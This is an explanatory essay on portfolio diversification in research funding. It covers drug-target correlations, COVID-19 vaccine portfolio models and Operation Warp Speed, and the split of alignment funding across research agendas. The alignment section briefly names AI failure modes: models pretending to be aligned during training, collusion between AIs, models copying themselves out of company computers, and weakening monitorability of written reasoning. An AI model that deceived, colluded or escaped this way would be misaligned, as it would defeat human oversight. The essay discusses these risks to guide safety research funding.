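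Companies often choose the same targets. The database lists 47,546 drugs with known targets but only 3,464 targets, an average of nearly 14 drugs each. Among drugs entering phase 1, the number per target rose from 1.04 in 1998 to 1.99 in 2023. When the approval rate of other drugs with the same target was one percentage point higher, a drug's own chance of approval was about 0.94 points higher. This relationship barely changed when Conter and Ion took account of the type of disease and drug.

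They then built portfolios of 20 drugs by choosing a target at random, adding every drug aimed at it that started development that year, and repeating until the portfolio was full. These portfolios had a higher standard deviation than portfolios of randomly chosen drugs in all 16 years, by between 11% and 52%. Their average return was lower in nine of the years, and their ratio of average return to standard deviation was lower every year, by up to 33%.

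The standard deviation increases by about 25% on average. By the equal-correlation formula, an average correlation of only 0.03 would have this effect on 20 projects. The correlation is so low because few targets had more than one or two new drugs in a year, so most pairs of drugs in these portfolios still had different targets. Conter and Ion think real companies' portfolios look more like these than like random ones, because each target requires specialized knowledge. A company that works on a handful of targets for many years could have a much higher average correlation. But a second drug for the same target can still be a good investment if the company can wait for the first one's results before paying for it.

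### When the average project loses money

Diversification makes a portfolio's return more predictable, but that return may still be a loss. Barberio and colleagues (2022) simulated a portfolio of 120 candidate mRNA vaccines for infectious diseases that could cause future epidemics. The simulated investors lost an average of 6.0% a year.

Adding projects can't solve this problem, as a simple example shows. Suppose each project costs 100 and has a 10% chance of earning 800, so it loses 20 on average. An investor in ten independent projects needs at least two successes to make a profit and has a 26% chance of getting them. An investor in 1,000 such projects can expect 100 successes but needs more than 125 to make a profit, and the chance of that is below 1%. The larger portfolio is safer only in that its return is likely to be closer to the expected loss of 20%.

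Cheaper bonds don't help much either, since somebody has to bear the loss. To attract private money, a government or charity has to raise the expected return by paying part of the cost or promising to buy successful vaccines. This can still be a good use of public money, because preventing an epidemic may be worth far more to society than a vaccine maker can charge.

### What investors built

The proposal doesn't seem to have led to a fund that finances early-stage drugs with layers of bonds, and Conter and Ion still discuss the method as a potential solution. Lo said in 2015 that he had no plans to launch one. The closest businesses at the time were companies that buy drug royalties. The largest, Royalty Pharma, managed $8 billion and had financed purchases with debt, but it bought royalties only on drugs that were approved or in phase 3. This shows that lenders will accept a pool of drugs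 as security, but only after most of the scientific risk has passed.

The best-known attempt to apply the idea to earlier research is BridgeBio, an American company that develops drugs for genetic diseases. Neil Kumar, a former student of Lo's, founded it in 2015 to test Lo's ideas, according to Century of Bio. In *Applications of Portfolio Theory to Accelerating Biomedical Innovation*, Kumar, Lo and colleagues (2024) write that diversification, low correlation between programmes and faster trials have made early-stage drugs cheaper to finance. Genetic diseases suit this approach because they often have different causes, so being wrong about one usually gives little reason to doubt the others.

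By Lo's count, reported in pharmaphorum's *Bridging the “risk gap” in biotech investing*, BridgeBio has had 30 development programmes, 20 clinical trials and three US approvals since 2015. In Conter and Ion's data, an average of 8.3% of drugs get from laboratory tests to approval. At that rate, 30 programmes would eventually produce about 2.5 approved drugs. BridgeBio's record is respectable, and unfinished programmes may add to it, but three approvals are too few to show that its method works better than average. Most of the favourable accounts also come from people with a stake in the company. Kumar runs it, and *Out of Grief, MIT's Andrew Lo Invented a Better Way to Finance* describes Lo as a co-founder and values the company at $9 billion.

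BridgeBio had many programmes but depended heavily on one. In December 2021 its shares lost about 70% of their value in a day after a heart drug missed its main goal in the first part of a phase 3 trial. The drug later succeeded and won approval. A portfolio with half its value in one project and the rest split equally among 29 others is only about as diversified as four independent projects of equal size.

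## COVID-19 vaccines: spreading bets across technologies

A drug fund earns more with every drug that succeeds, but in a pandemic most of the benefit comes from having one good vaccine early. In 2020 governments therefore had to decide which vaccine factories to pay for before trials had shown which vaccines worked. Manufacturers had little reason to take that risk themselves. *Expanding capacity for vaccines* (Athey, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) puts the price they received at $6 to $40 per course (all the doses one person needs), and the benefit to society of starting a factory before the trials ended at about $1,000 for each course it could make in a year.

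*Preparing for a Pandemic* (Ahuja, Athey and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that these economists built to advise governments on the choice of vaccines, and updated during 2020. They listed the reasons why vaccines might fail together instead of estimating correlations.

### Four levels of failure

In the model, a vaccine candidate succeeds only if nothing goes wrong at any of four levels. A platform is a general technology for making vaccines, such as killing the target virus (inactivated vaccines), using a harmless virus to carry one of the target virus's genes (viral vectors), or delivering genetic instructions as RNA or DNA. A subcategory is a variant of a platform, such as viral vectors made from adenoviruses. The probabilities are guesses that Ahuja and colleagues made in August 2020 from past data and talks with experts.

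| Level | Example of a problem | Chance of no problem |
|---|---|---|
| Any vaccine | The disease is as hard to vaccinate against as malaria | 0.9 |
| Platform | RNA vaccines don't work in people | 0.8 if established, 0.6 for RNA, 0.4 for DNA |
| Subcategory | Adenoviruses are poor carriers, though measles virus would work | 0.8 |
| Candidate | This vaccine has bad side effects or is hard to manufacture | 0.5 in phase 3, 0.32 in phase 2, 0.23 in phase 1, 0.14 before human trials |

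A phase 3 candidate on an established platform therefore has a 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.288 chance of success, and an RNA candidate at the same stage has a 0.216 chance. Success here requires both approval and the manufacturer quickly reaching large-scale production.

The correlations depend on the levels that two candidates share. Two phase 3 candidates in the same subcategory share the first three levels, so the probabilities for those levels are counted only once, and the chance that both candidates succeed is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5² = 0.144. If they were independent, it would be 0.288² = 0.083. By the formula for projects that either succeed or fail, the correlation is (0.144 − 0.083) / (0.288 × 0.712) = 0.30.

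| Two phase 3 candidates on established platforms | Chance that both succeed | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Same subcategory | 0.144 | 0.30 |
| Same platform, different subcategories | 0.115 | 0.16 |
| Different platforms | 0.092 | 0.04 |

Athey and colleagues used the model to build a portfolio by repeatedly adding the candidate that most increased the chance of at least one success.

| Number of candidates | Latest addition | Its own chance | Chance of at least one success |
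|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inactivated, phase 3 | 28.8% | 28.8% |
| 2 | Adenovirus vector, phase 3 | 28.8% | 48.4% |
| 3 | mRNA, phase 3 | 21.6% | 58.4% |
| 4 | Second inactivated, phase 3 | 28.8% | 65.8% |
| 5 | Protein, phase 2 | 18.4% | 70.8% |
| 10 | Second adenovirus vector, phase 2 | 18.4% | 82.1% |
| 20 | Protein, phase 1 | 13.2% | 87.3% |

The mRNA candidate is chosen third, ahead of an inactivated vaccine with a higher individual chance of success, because the portfolio already contains an inactivated vaccine. The mRNA candidate adds 10.0 percentage points to the chance of at least one success, only slightly more than the 9.8 that the second inactivated vaccine would have added, so the order would change if the RNA platform had a 0.58 chance of working instead of 0.6. Choosing the four candidates with the highest individual chances would give three inactivated vaccines and one adenovirus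 vaccine, with a 63% chance of at least one success instead of 66%.

If the twenty candidates were independent, the chance that all of them fail would be 2%. The shared levels raise it to nearly 13%, and the first level alone accounts for 10%.

### Diversifying without minding risk

Ahuja and colleagues' planner maximizes expected benefit minus the cost of factories, with no penalty for variance. The planner still diversifies because each extra unit of working capacity brings a smaller benefit than the last. Doubling capacity halves the time needed to vaccinate everyone, but doubling it again saves only a quarter of the original time. The first doses go to health workers and the elderly, and in the model, vaccinating one of them is worth five to ten times as much as vaccinating anyone else. Once 70% of the population is vaccinated, further doses bring no benefit.

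Suppose a planner can buy two units of capacity, where one working unit is worth 70 and two together are worth 100. Each vaccine candidate has a 0.288 chance of success.

| How the planner uses two units | Expected benefit |
|---|---|
| Both for one candidate | 28.8 |
| One each for two candidates in the same subcategory | 34.6 |
| One each for two candidates on different platforms | 36.6 |

If one unit were worth 50 instead of 70, the three plans would be equally good.

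### How many candidates to fund

The table gives the main results for a factory cost of $10 per course of yearly capacity, assuming that early investment brings vaccination forward by three months.

| | Candidates | Expected benefit per person | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 | $923 | $170 |
| Germany | 21 | $856 | $164 |
| Chile | 12 | $183 | $70 |
| Average low-income country | 1.3 | $0.58 | $0.26 |

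Richer countries invest in more candidates mainly because a shorter pandemic prevents a larger loss of output there. But the last candidates add little. With half the budget, or $85 per American, the United States would fund 18 candidates and get an expected benefit of $775 per person, 84% of what the full budget would bring. The second $85 would add only $148. For the whole world, half the budget would bring about 80% of the expected benefit, though Ahuja and colleagues describe it as about three quarters. In another calculation, limiting the United States to five candidates reduces its net benefit by only 12%, from $247 billion to $217 billion.

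The advice also assumes that one country's orders don't affect the price. In the model, if every country followed the advice and supply were at its least flexible, the price would be about $40 and the United States should fund 12 candidates. With more flexible supply, the price would be about $20 and the United States should fund 18.

The number of candidates worth funding also depends on whether a planner can fund a candidate on a small scale. Ahuja and colleagues let the planner buy any amount of capacity, so 27 candidates cost the United States $55.5 billion. Athey and colleagues also considered a simpler programme in which each candidate gets a $10 billion factory big enough for the whole country. They found that funding fifteen candidates instead of five was worthwhile if vaccinating three months earlier was worth at least $825 billion, and they estimated that it was worth $1.6 trillion.

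Fifteen candidates are better than five in that comparison, but at a value of $1.6 trillion the best number is about thirteen. The fifteenth candidate's extra half a percentage point is worth about $8 billion, which is less than its factory costs. Ahuja and colleagues valued a three-month acceleration at only $390 billion for the United States alone. At that value, the sixth candidate is worth about $14 billion and the seventh slightly less than $10 billion, so the planner should stop at six.

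### A test of correlation that also changed the chances of success

Ahuja and colleagues tested what would happen if candidates in the same subcategory were more correlated. They doubled the chance of failure at the subcategory level, from 0.2 to 0.4, and halved each candidate's own chance of failure to keep its overall chance of success constant. The recommended number of candidates rose from 27 to 30 for the United States and from 12 to 23 for Chile, and the researchers concluded that countries would diversify more.

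But these two changes don't cancel out. The table multiplies the chances of success at the last two levels.

| Stage | Original model | Higher-correlation test |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 3 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 |
| Phase 2 | 0.8 × 0.32 = 0.26 | 0.6 × 0.66 = 0.40 |
| Phase 1 | 0.8 × 0.23 = 0.18 | 0.6 × 0.615 = 0.37 |
| Before human trials | 0.8 × 0.14 = 0.11 | 0.6 × 0.57 = 0.34 |

If Ahuja and colleagues ran the test as they describe it, it made early-stage candidates two or three times as likely to succeed, which is a good reason to fund more of them whatever their correlation. The results fit this explanation. Higher correlation alone would make a portfolio less valuable, but in the test the United States' expected benefit rises from $923 to $984, while its spending falls from $170 to $149 per person. In a separate test that only halved each candidate's own chance of failure,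 Chile's number rose to 24, so better odds could account for its whole increase.

Testing the effect of correlation alone would mean setting phase 3 candidates' chance at the last level to 0.667, which keeps 0.6 × 0.667 at 0.40. The correlation within a subcategory would rise from 0.30 to 0.53. A second candidate from the same subcategory would add 9.6 percentage points to the chance of at least one success instead of 14.4, and a third would add 3.2 instead of 7.2. A planner would fund fewer candidates in each subcategory but have more reason to enter new subcategories, so the total number of candidates could rise or fall.

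### Operation Warp Speed

The US government launched its vaccine programme, Operation Warp Speed, in May 2020. Its chief operating officer, General Gustave Perna, explained the strategy to the Senate in *Federal Coronavirus 2019 Response* (2021). The team wanted two candidates on each of four platforms, so that a problem with safety, effectiveness, manufacturing or timing on one platform would not stop the programme. Different platforms might also suit different groups, such as children and the elderly.

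The programme selected six vaccine candidates on three platforms, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by Congress's auditors. The programme supported no candidates on the fourth platform, which uses live viruses that can still multiply in the body. Merck abandoned its two vaccines of that kind in January 2021 after they produced weak immune responses.

| Platform | Company | Outcome |
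|---|---|---|
| mRNA | Pfizer/BioNTech | US emergency authorization, December 2020 |
| mRNA | Moderna | US emergency authorization, December 2020 |
| Adenovirus vector | Janssen | US emergency authorization, February 2021; later restricted because of rare blood clots |
| Adenovirus vector | AstraZeneca | EU authorization, January 2021; never authorized in the United States |
| Protein | Novavax | US emergency authorization, July 2022 |
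| Protein | Sanofi/GSK | EU approval as a booster, November 2022 |

Operation Warp Speed spent about $18 billion. Before it began, Athey and other economists had published an article recommending $70 billion for 15 to 20 vaccine candidates. *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations* (D'Souza, Hoyt and colleagues, 2025) credits the programme with cutting vaccine development from the typical ten years to ten months. However, Pfizer's contract only promised to buy doses if the vaccine succeeded, so the company bore the risk of building factories before it knew whether the vaccine worked.

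Spreading money across platforms proved useful. The two mRNA vaccines were the first that Americans received, although the August 2020 model gave their platform lower odds of success than the established platforms. The blood clots occurred with both adenovirus vaccines, and the subcategory level represents this kind of shared problem.

The programme's officials and the modellers also classified the platforms differently. According to GAO, the type of viral vector that Janssen and AstraZeneca used was, like mRNA, new to licensed vaccines. Ahuja and colleagues counted viral vectors among the platforms with a long record and gave them a 0.8 chance of working. If they had used 0.6 instead, a phase 3 adenovirus vaccine would have had the same 0.216 chance of success as a phase 3 mRNA vaccine.

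### Were the chances too low, or the correlations?

Five of the six candidates had won authorization in the United States or the EU by the time Athey and colleagues wrote, and the sixth won it later. The August 2020 model gives only a 2% chance of five or more successes, even if each of the six is given a phase 3 candidate's odds of success. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that the result may have been luck, or that they may have underestimated either the chance of success or the correlation between candidates.

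The table compares the model with two simple alternatives. In the second row, each candidate has a high chance of success and the outcomes are independent. In the third row, all six candidates depend on one assumption, which holds with probability 0.36. If it holds, each candidate succeeds with probability 0.8.

| Belief about the six candidates | Each candidate's chance | Correlation | Chance of at least five successes |
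|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 model | 0.22 to 0.29 | 0.04 to 0.36 | 2% |
| High chance of success | 0.80 | 0 | 66% |
| Strong common cause | 0.29 | 0.72 | 24% |

Both alternatives explain the outcome much better than the model does, but the outcome is only weak evidence for one over the other. Someone who considered them equally likely beforehand would now give the high chance of success a probability of about 73%. Each pandemic provides only one observation of a cause that affects every vaccine, however many candidates there are. If all six candidates failed in the next pandemic, that would be strong evidence for the common cause.

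In the next portfolio, a planner needs only a few candidates if each has a high chance of success, but if their results depend on a common cause, the planner should look for vaccines that don't share it. Athey and colleagues accept that they may have recommended portfolios that were too large because they set the chances of success or the correlations between candidates too low. Their point about correlations conflicts with the earlier test, in which higher correlations increased the number of candidates.

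The six candidates weren't a random sample either. Athey and colleagues point out that officials may have had inside information about which vaccines were promising, and the programme's funding and help probably raised the chances of those it chose. If success means large-scale production within months, as it does in the model, fewer than five succeeded. Novavax's American authorization came 19 months after Pfizer's, and AstraZeneca delivered only a third of the 300 million doses due to the EU by the contract date.

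Other forecasters were also too pessimistic. A portfolio model from April 2020, quoted in Applied Clinical Trials' *Simulation model for productivity risk and GDP impact forecasting*, gave a 40% chance that no vaccine would be approved within 18 months and only a 7% chance that more than two would. *COVID-19 Vaccine Predictions* (McDonnell, Van Exan and colleagues, 2020) combined trial data with the opinions of 16 experts from government, universities and industry. Users of the model could change every success rate, including adjustments for a vaccine's platform and funding. McDonnell and colleagues warned that other public health measures might be needed for years, and they called for a wider and more diversified portfolio of vaccines, as forecasters who are pessimistic about single candidates tend to do.

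The strongest criticism of actual spending is about factory size more than the number of vaccine candidates. Ahuja and colleagues compared the actual capacity for approved vaccines with the capacity that spending based on their model would have bought for the same vaccines.

| | Capacity, billion courses a year | 70% of people vaccinated by |
|---|---|---|
| United States, actual | 0.45 | July 2021 |
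| United States, recommended | 1.05 | March 2021 |
| World, actual | 3.75 | June 2022 |
| World, recommended | 7.12 | October 2021 |

They valued the faster schedule at $167 billion for the United States and $1.14 trillion for the world. Both schedules use the same vaccines, so none of this gain comes from adding different ones. They acknowledge that diversification turned out not to be critical in this pandemic, though nobody could have known that in advance.

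### Choosing platforms before the disease is known

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), a non-profit funder, had faced a similar choice two years before COVID-19. It wanted platforms that could quickly produce a vaccine against an unknown disease, but it had about $140 million for 16 projects that together would have cost $390 million. *Prioritizing investments in rapid response vaccine technologies for emerging infections* (Gouglas and Marsh, 2021) describes the analysis that supported its decision.

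Reviewers estimated each project's chance of passing seven tests, including safety, speed of manufacture and the competence of the team. The product of these seven probabilities was the project's estimated chance of success. For each platform, Gouglas and Marsh then calculated the chance that at least one project would succeed.

They also asked 48 experts to choose between imaginary portfolios, and used the answers to estimate how much the experts valued a higher chance of success on each platform.

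| Platform | Value of the first step | Value of the second step |
|---|---|---|
| RNA (steps of 30 percentage points) | 1.31 | 0.36 |
| Viral vector (30 points) | 1.17 | 0.46 |
| DNA (28 points) | 0.83 | 0.12 |
| Protein (20 points) | 0.71 | 0.27 |

Raising the chance of a working RNA platform from 0% to 30% was worth more than three times as much as raising it from 30% to 60%, which gives the planner a reason to spread money across platforms.

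Unlike Ahuja and colleagues, Gouglas and Marsh treated projects on the same platform as independent. Under that assumption, two projects that each have a 28.8% chance of success have a 49% chance of at least one success. With the common causes of failure in the COVID-19 model, the chance is 43% for two such projects in the same subcategory. The experts' preferences might correct part of this error if the experts had shared failures in mind, but the survey had no question about why they wanted variety.

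The portfolio with the highest expected value within the budget had two RNA, two viral-vector and two protein projects, and CEPI's scientific advisers recommended the same six. It also did best on the mean-Gini test, but had only a 54% chance of being better than the second-ranked portfolio. The reviewers had lowered their estimates after meeting to discuss them, so most platforms never reached the range where extra success adds less value. As a result, the optimized portfolios differed only slightly from those produced by ranking projects on chance of success per dollar.

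CEPI's board approved four of the six and dropped the two riskiest. The four it kept appear in more than 80% of the 88 portfolios closest to the best one, while the two it dropped appear in 56% and 42%. The board's decision therefore resembles the approach recommended in robust portfolio modelling, which is to fund the core projects and examine the borderline ones more closely. Gouglas and Marsh had no data on how much risk the board would accept, so they could not say whether dropping the two was a mistake.

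One of the four used a "molecular clamp" to hold a viral protein in shape. The University of Queensland used this technique for a COVID-19 vaccine, and the Australian government agreed to buy 51 million doses. The university abandoned the vaccine because it caused false positives in HIV tests. Even if a list of seven general tests includes "safety", it may not prompt reviewers to think of a problem like this.

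*Optimal global spending for group A Streptococcus vaccine research and development* uses a model closer to Ahuja and colleagues', with separate probabilities of success for each approach and for the projects that use it. Industry experts put each approach's chance of being workable at 90%, arguing that funders would not support one with poor prospects. If two approaches are independent, this assumption implies only a 1% chance that neither works, so a third would add little.

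### Giving up a platform

Despite the success of the mRNA vaccines, the US Department of Health and Human Services announced in August 2025 that it would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million and move the money to other platforms. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, argued that mRNA vaccines do not protect effectively against infections such as COVID-19 and flu. The 2020 trials had found about 95% efficacy against COVID-19, although protection against infection weakened later. In May 2025, the department had announced a $500 million programme for vaccines made from whole inactivated viruses.

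In the 2020 model, a portfolio confined to a single subcategory of an established platform has at most a 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 58% chance of success, however many candidates it contains. The best six candidates across platforms have a 74.5% chance. A planner can also justify including mRNA without being confident that it will work. If a portfolio already has two inactivated vaccines and one adenovirus vaccine, all in phase 3, an mRNA candidate is a better fourth choice than another inactivated one as long as the mRNA platform has more than about a 38% chance of working.

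These figures reflect expert opinion on COVID-19 in August 2020, and the platforms may perform differently against the next disease. Other governments and charities can keep mRNA research going, but private investors are unlikely to replace public money on their own, since the mRNA portfolio that Barberio and colleagues simulated lost money. A country that drops a platform can still buy the resulting vaccines abroad. In 2020 many governments feared that exporters would keep doses for their own people, though most exporters honoured their contracts.

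## Splitting alignment funding across research agendas

Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend, including systems more capable than the people supervising them. Like vaccine planners in 2020, its funders have to support several approaches before anyone knows which will work. The vaccine planners could start from decades of trial results. Alignment funders have no past success rates for research agendas, which are lines of research with their own methods and assumptions about how AI could be made safe, so nearly every input to a portfolio model would be a guess.

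### How people and money are divided

Most alignment researchers train models on feedback about their outputs, study what happens inside a model, watch models for signs of misbehaviour, use AI to help people supervise stronger AI, design systems meant to be safer from the start, or develop mathematical theory. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates how many people work full-time on each agenda. The table gives examples.

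| Agenda | What researchers do | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Adjust models by feedback on their outputs | Over 500 |
| Reverse engineering | Work out the algorithms inside a model | 100–200 |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour | 10–100 |
| Guaranteed-safe AI | Get AI to produce outputs that provably meet a safety specification | 10–100 |
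| Control | Get useful work from models that may be trying to cause harm | 5–50 |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | Use weaker models to supervise stronger ones | 2–20 |
| Scientist AI | Build systems that explain and predict but have no goals of their own | 1–10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Define mathematically what it means for an AI to be aligned | 3 |

These figures are rough. Arb Research spent about two hours on each agenda, and some of the ranges span a factor of ten. But even at the top of its range, Scientist AI has at most a fiftieth as many people as iterative alignment.

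AI companies pay for most iterative alignment. The smaller agendas depend more on governments and charities, such as ARIA, a British government research agency, and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a charitable funder that also paid for Arb Research's review. Figures for funding are scarcer than headcounts. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan et al., 2025) mentions a call for proposals that closed in April 2025, in which Open Philanthropy planned to spend $40 million on 21 research areas.

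No alignment funder appears to have published a mean-variance model of its grants. People in the field talk about portfolios, but usually in a less formal sense.

### Spreading out or following the crowd

Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, argued that research teams should work from different assumptions because nobody knows how advanced AI will be designed. Some of the work may turn out to be useless, but diversifying makes it more likely that at least some teams are right. One assumption concerns how closely future systems will resemble current ones. If they are similar, researchers can learn a lot by testing today's systems, and if not, theory and new designs matter more. Teams also differ on whether to define safe behaviour directly or have a system learn it from people, and on whether to build one unified system or many separate parts that can check each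 other.

By this standard, an agenda is worth pursuing if it covers a reasonable assumption that others leave out. Krakovna's example was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose work was controversial but relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring. The assumption must be reasonable because other groups may have correctly rejected an unusual agenda rather than overlooked it.

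The main reply to Krakovna is that researchers may converge on an approach because it is good. Suppose one of two approaches is better, and a funder initially has no idea which. Ten researchers each have a 60% chance of recognizing the better one. If seven of them independently choose approach A and three choose B, the funder should be about 84% confident that A is better.

But if the seven were following one influential colleague, their choices count as one opinion against three, and the funder should be only 31% confident in A. The value of a consensus therefore depends on how people came to share it. The main method of iterative alignment is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that companies would want RLHF even if they weren't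 concerned about catastrophe, because it makes models more helpful and less likely to insult customers. So many people work on it partly because companies want better products. O'Brien and colleagues worry that funders without a good guide to priorities will favour the most visible laboratories and the prevailing methods.

Agreement among researchers is more informative when it follows a test. For example, Google DeepMind's interpretability team deprioritized sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a model's internal activity into recognizable concepts, after negative results on practical tasks. A funder can learn more from that decision than from how many people adopted the tool when it was new.

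Even if the consensus about the best research agenda is correct, the next grant may do more good elsewhere. If 500 people already work on the best agenda, one more may add less there than on the second-best.

### What specialists have been asked

Surveys of specialists are the obvious source of inputs for a portfolio model. O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and 53 responded. Respondents chose the fields they knew and, for each area, rated their agreement with two statements on a five-point scale. The first was that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The second was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable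 progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score out of 25. The table includes the five areas with the highest scores, the area with the most raters, and three other areas closely related to alignment.

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new capabilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.3 | 3–4 |
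| Testing for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.2 | 3 |
| Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.2 | 4 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.7 | 9 |
| Testing for hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.1 | 4 |
| Detecting hidden capabilities | 4.38 | 4.25 | 18.6 | 16 |
| Controlling untrusted models | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.0 | 4 |
| Finding out what a model knows but doesn't say | 4.25 | 3.25 | 13.8 | 8 |
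| Iterated distillation and amplification | 4.00 | 3.22 | 12.9 | 9 |

Four of the top five scores come from three or four people each. Small groups produce extreme averages by chance more often than large groups do, so the scores need to be shrunk toward the mean before they are ranked. As a guess, suppose the areas' true scores average 13 with a standard deviation of 2.5, and a score from n raters has an error standard deviation of 5.5/sqrt(n). The corrected score for weapons testing then falls from 20.2 to 15.8, below the score for detecting hidden capabilities, which has 16 raters and falls only from 18.6 to 17.3.

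Respondents gave 546 assessments, about five per area, and O'Brien and colleagues dropped 29 areas with fewer than three ratings. They ask readers to treat the results as one piece of evidence among many. Respondents also rated fields they knew, which often means fields they work in. All but one respondent found at least one area both important and tractable. This is encouraging, but it may partly reflect optimism about their own work, which the leaders of clinical trials also showed.

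A portfolio model couldn't use these ratings directly, even if there were many more of them. The ratings measure agreement, not probability, so two people can strongly agree that an area would significantly reduce risk even if one expects a reduction of 5% and the other expects 50%. The question about tractability covers only one funding level, so it doesn't measure how quickly returns diminish. Respondents also rated each area separately, so their answers don't indicate which areas would fail together.

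The single funding level also puts expensive research at a disadvantage. Several areas scored well on importance but poorly on tractability, including securing the supply chain for AI software and preventing models from copying themselves out of a company's computers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest larger programmes lasting several years for such areas. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* ranks security work separately by importance and by cost-effectiveness. Shared tools and practices for responding to incidents are the most cost-effective, while the most important priorities tend to need governments, large institutions or deep technical research. A single score makes it harder for a funder to see this trade-off between importance and cost-effectiveness.

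### Which techniques fail under the same conditions

Dung and Mai studied the missing input, correlation, by asking what would defeat each of seven alignment techniques. Besides RLHF, they considered these six:

- reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI system rates outputs according to written principles
- weak-to-strong generalization
- debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge
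- representation engineering, which finds and changes the internal patterns that correspond to concepts such as honesty
- iterated distillation and amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems, then trains a stronger system on the results
- Scientist AI.

The table shows which techniques may fail under each of seven conditions. "Cost" means nobody will accept the technique's expense or loss of performance. "Jumps" means AI becomes extremely capable or improves suddenly, and "deception" means models start pretending to be aligned early in training. "Spillover" means training on one narrow harmful task makes a model behave badly in general. "Checking" means judging work is not much easier than doing it, and "generalization" means models apply their alignment training to new situations in dangerous ways.

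| | Cost | Jumps | Deception | Collusion between AIs | Spillover | Checking | Generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
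| Amplification | yes | no | unclear | unclear | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |

("Unclear" includes three cases in which Dung and Mai's detailed discussion and summary table point different ways.)

The first three techniques are cheap and easy to combine with current training methods, but all five conditions that could defeat RLHF could also defeat the other two. Funding all three therefore provides much less protection than funding three techniques with separate weaknesses would. Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering, because dangerous generalization is the only condition that clearly threatens both, but nobody has yet shown that debate works in a highly capable general system. Scientist AI has the fewest clear weaknesses, but it would probably be less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable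 future. Dung and Mai doubt that competing companies would accept this limitation, so they suggest public projects instead.

In one example, ten alignment techniques each have a 10% chance of failure. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. A 5% risk of a condition that defeats all ten would raise that chance to just over 5%, even if each technique's overall chance of failure stayed at 10%.

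A count of shared conditions does not give the correlation between two techniques' failures, because some conditions are more likely than others. In the table, RLHF shares four conditions with debate and only two with representation engineering, but debate could still be the better backup for RLHF. Suppose early deception has a 50% chance of occurring, while capability jumps, collusion, spillover and difficult checking each have a 10% chance. Assume also that these conditions are independent and always defeat any technique exposed to them. Setting aside dangerous generalization, which threatens all three techniques, RLHF and representation engineering would fail together 50% of the time, and RLHF and debate only 31%.

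Dung and Mai call their analysis highly exploratory, and the conditions come from their own reading of the literature. The analysis is more useful for grouping techniques than for estimating correlations. It also leaves out monitoring and control, where a common cause of failure is already visible, because several of these methods rely on models' written reasoning staying informative. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, finds that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The underlying study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), reports that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

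### How much quality to trade for variety

Dung and Mai advise funders to favour techniques that fail for different reasons, often even over more reliable techniques that fail for the same reasons. A hypothetical example shows how far a funder should take this advice.

A funder already supports one agenda and can add a second, and needs only one to succeed. The calculation assumes that some approach to alignment can work, since otherwise every choice would fail equally. Under this assumption, each agenda has a probability s of success. Agendas in the same family share a further assumption, and all of them fail if it is false. If it is true, each succeeds independently with a higher probability, a, so the shared assumption holds with probability s/a. This is a simpler version of the common-cause model for COVID-19 vaccines.

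A second agenda from the same family helps only if the shared assumption holds, the first agenda fails and the second succeeds. It therefore adds

(s/a) × (1 − a) × a = s(1 − a)

to the chance of at least one success. An agenda from a different family, with its own chance t, adds t(1 − s). The two are equally valuable when

t = s(1 − a) / (1 − s)

With s = 0.2, this gives the following results.

| a | Chance that the shared assumption holds | Correlation within the family | Break-even chance for an outside agenda | Distance below s |
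|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 91% | 0.025 | 0.195 | 3% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.15 | 25% |
| 0.8 | 25% | 0.75 | 0.05 | 75% |

The last column equals the correlation, apart from rounding. If two agendas in the same family have a correlation of 0.25, the funder should accept an outside agenda that is up to 25% less likely to succeed. The right trade-off between likelihood of success and variety therefore depends on how confident the funder is in the shared assumption. A funder who is 91% sure of it should nearly always choose the agenda with the best chance of success, while one who gives it a 25% chance should prefer almost any credible agenda outside the family.

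Listing a family's assumptions is a first step towards a better guess. Arb Research's summary of the reasoning behind iterative alignment includes seven assumptions and a possible eighth. Two of them are that models learn broadly humanlike concepts and that models would find it hard to deceive people without practice. The table shows what different levels of confidence in the seven would imply if they were independent and iterative alignment needed all of them.

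| Confidence in each assumption | Chance that all seven hold | Acceptable loss of quality |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 87% | 4% |
| 90% | 48% | 27% |
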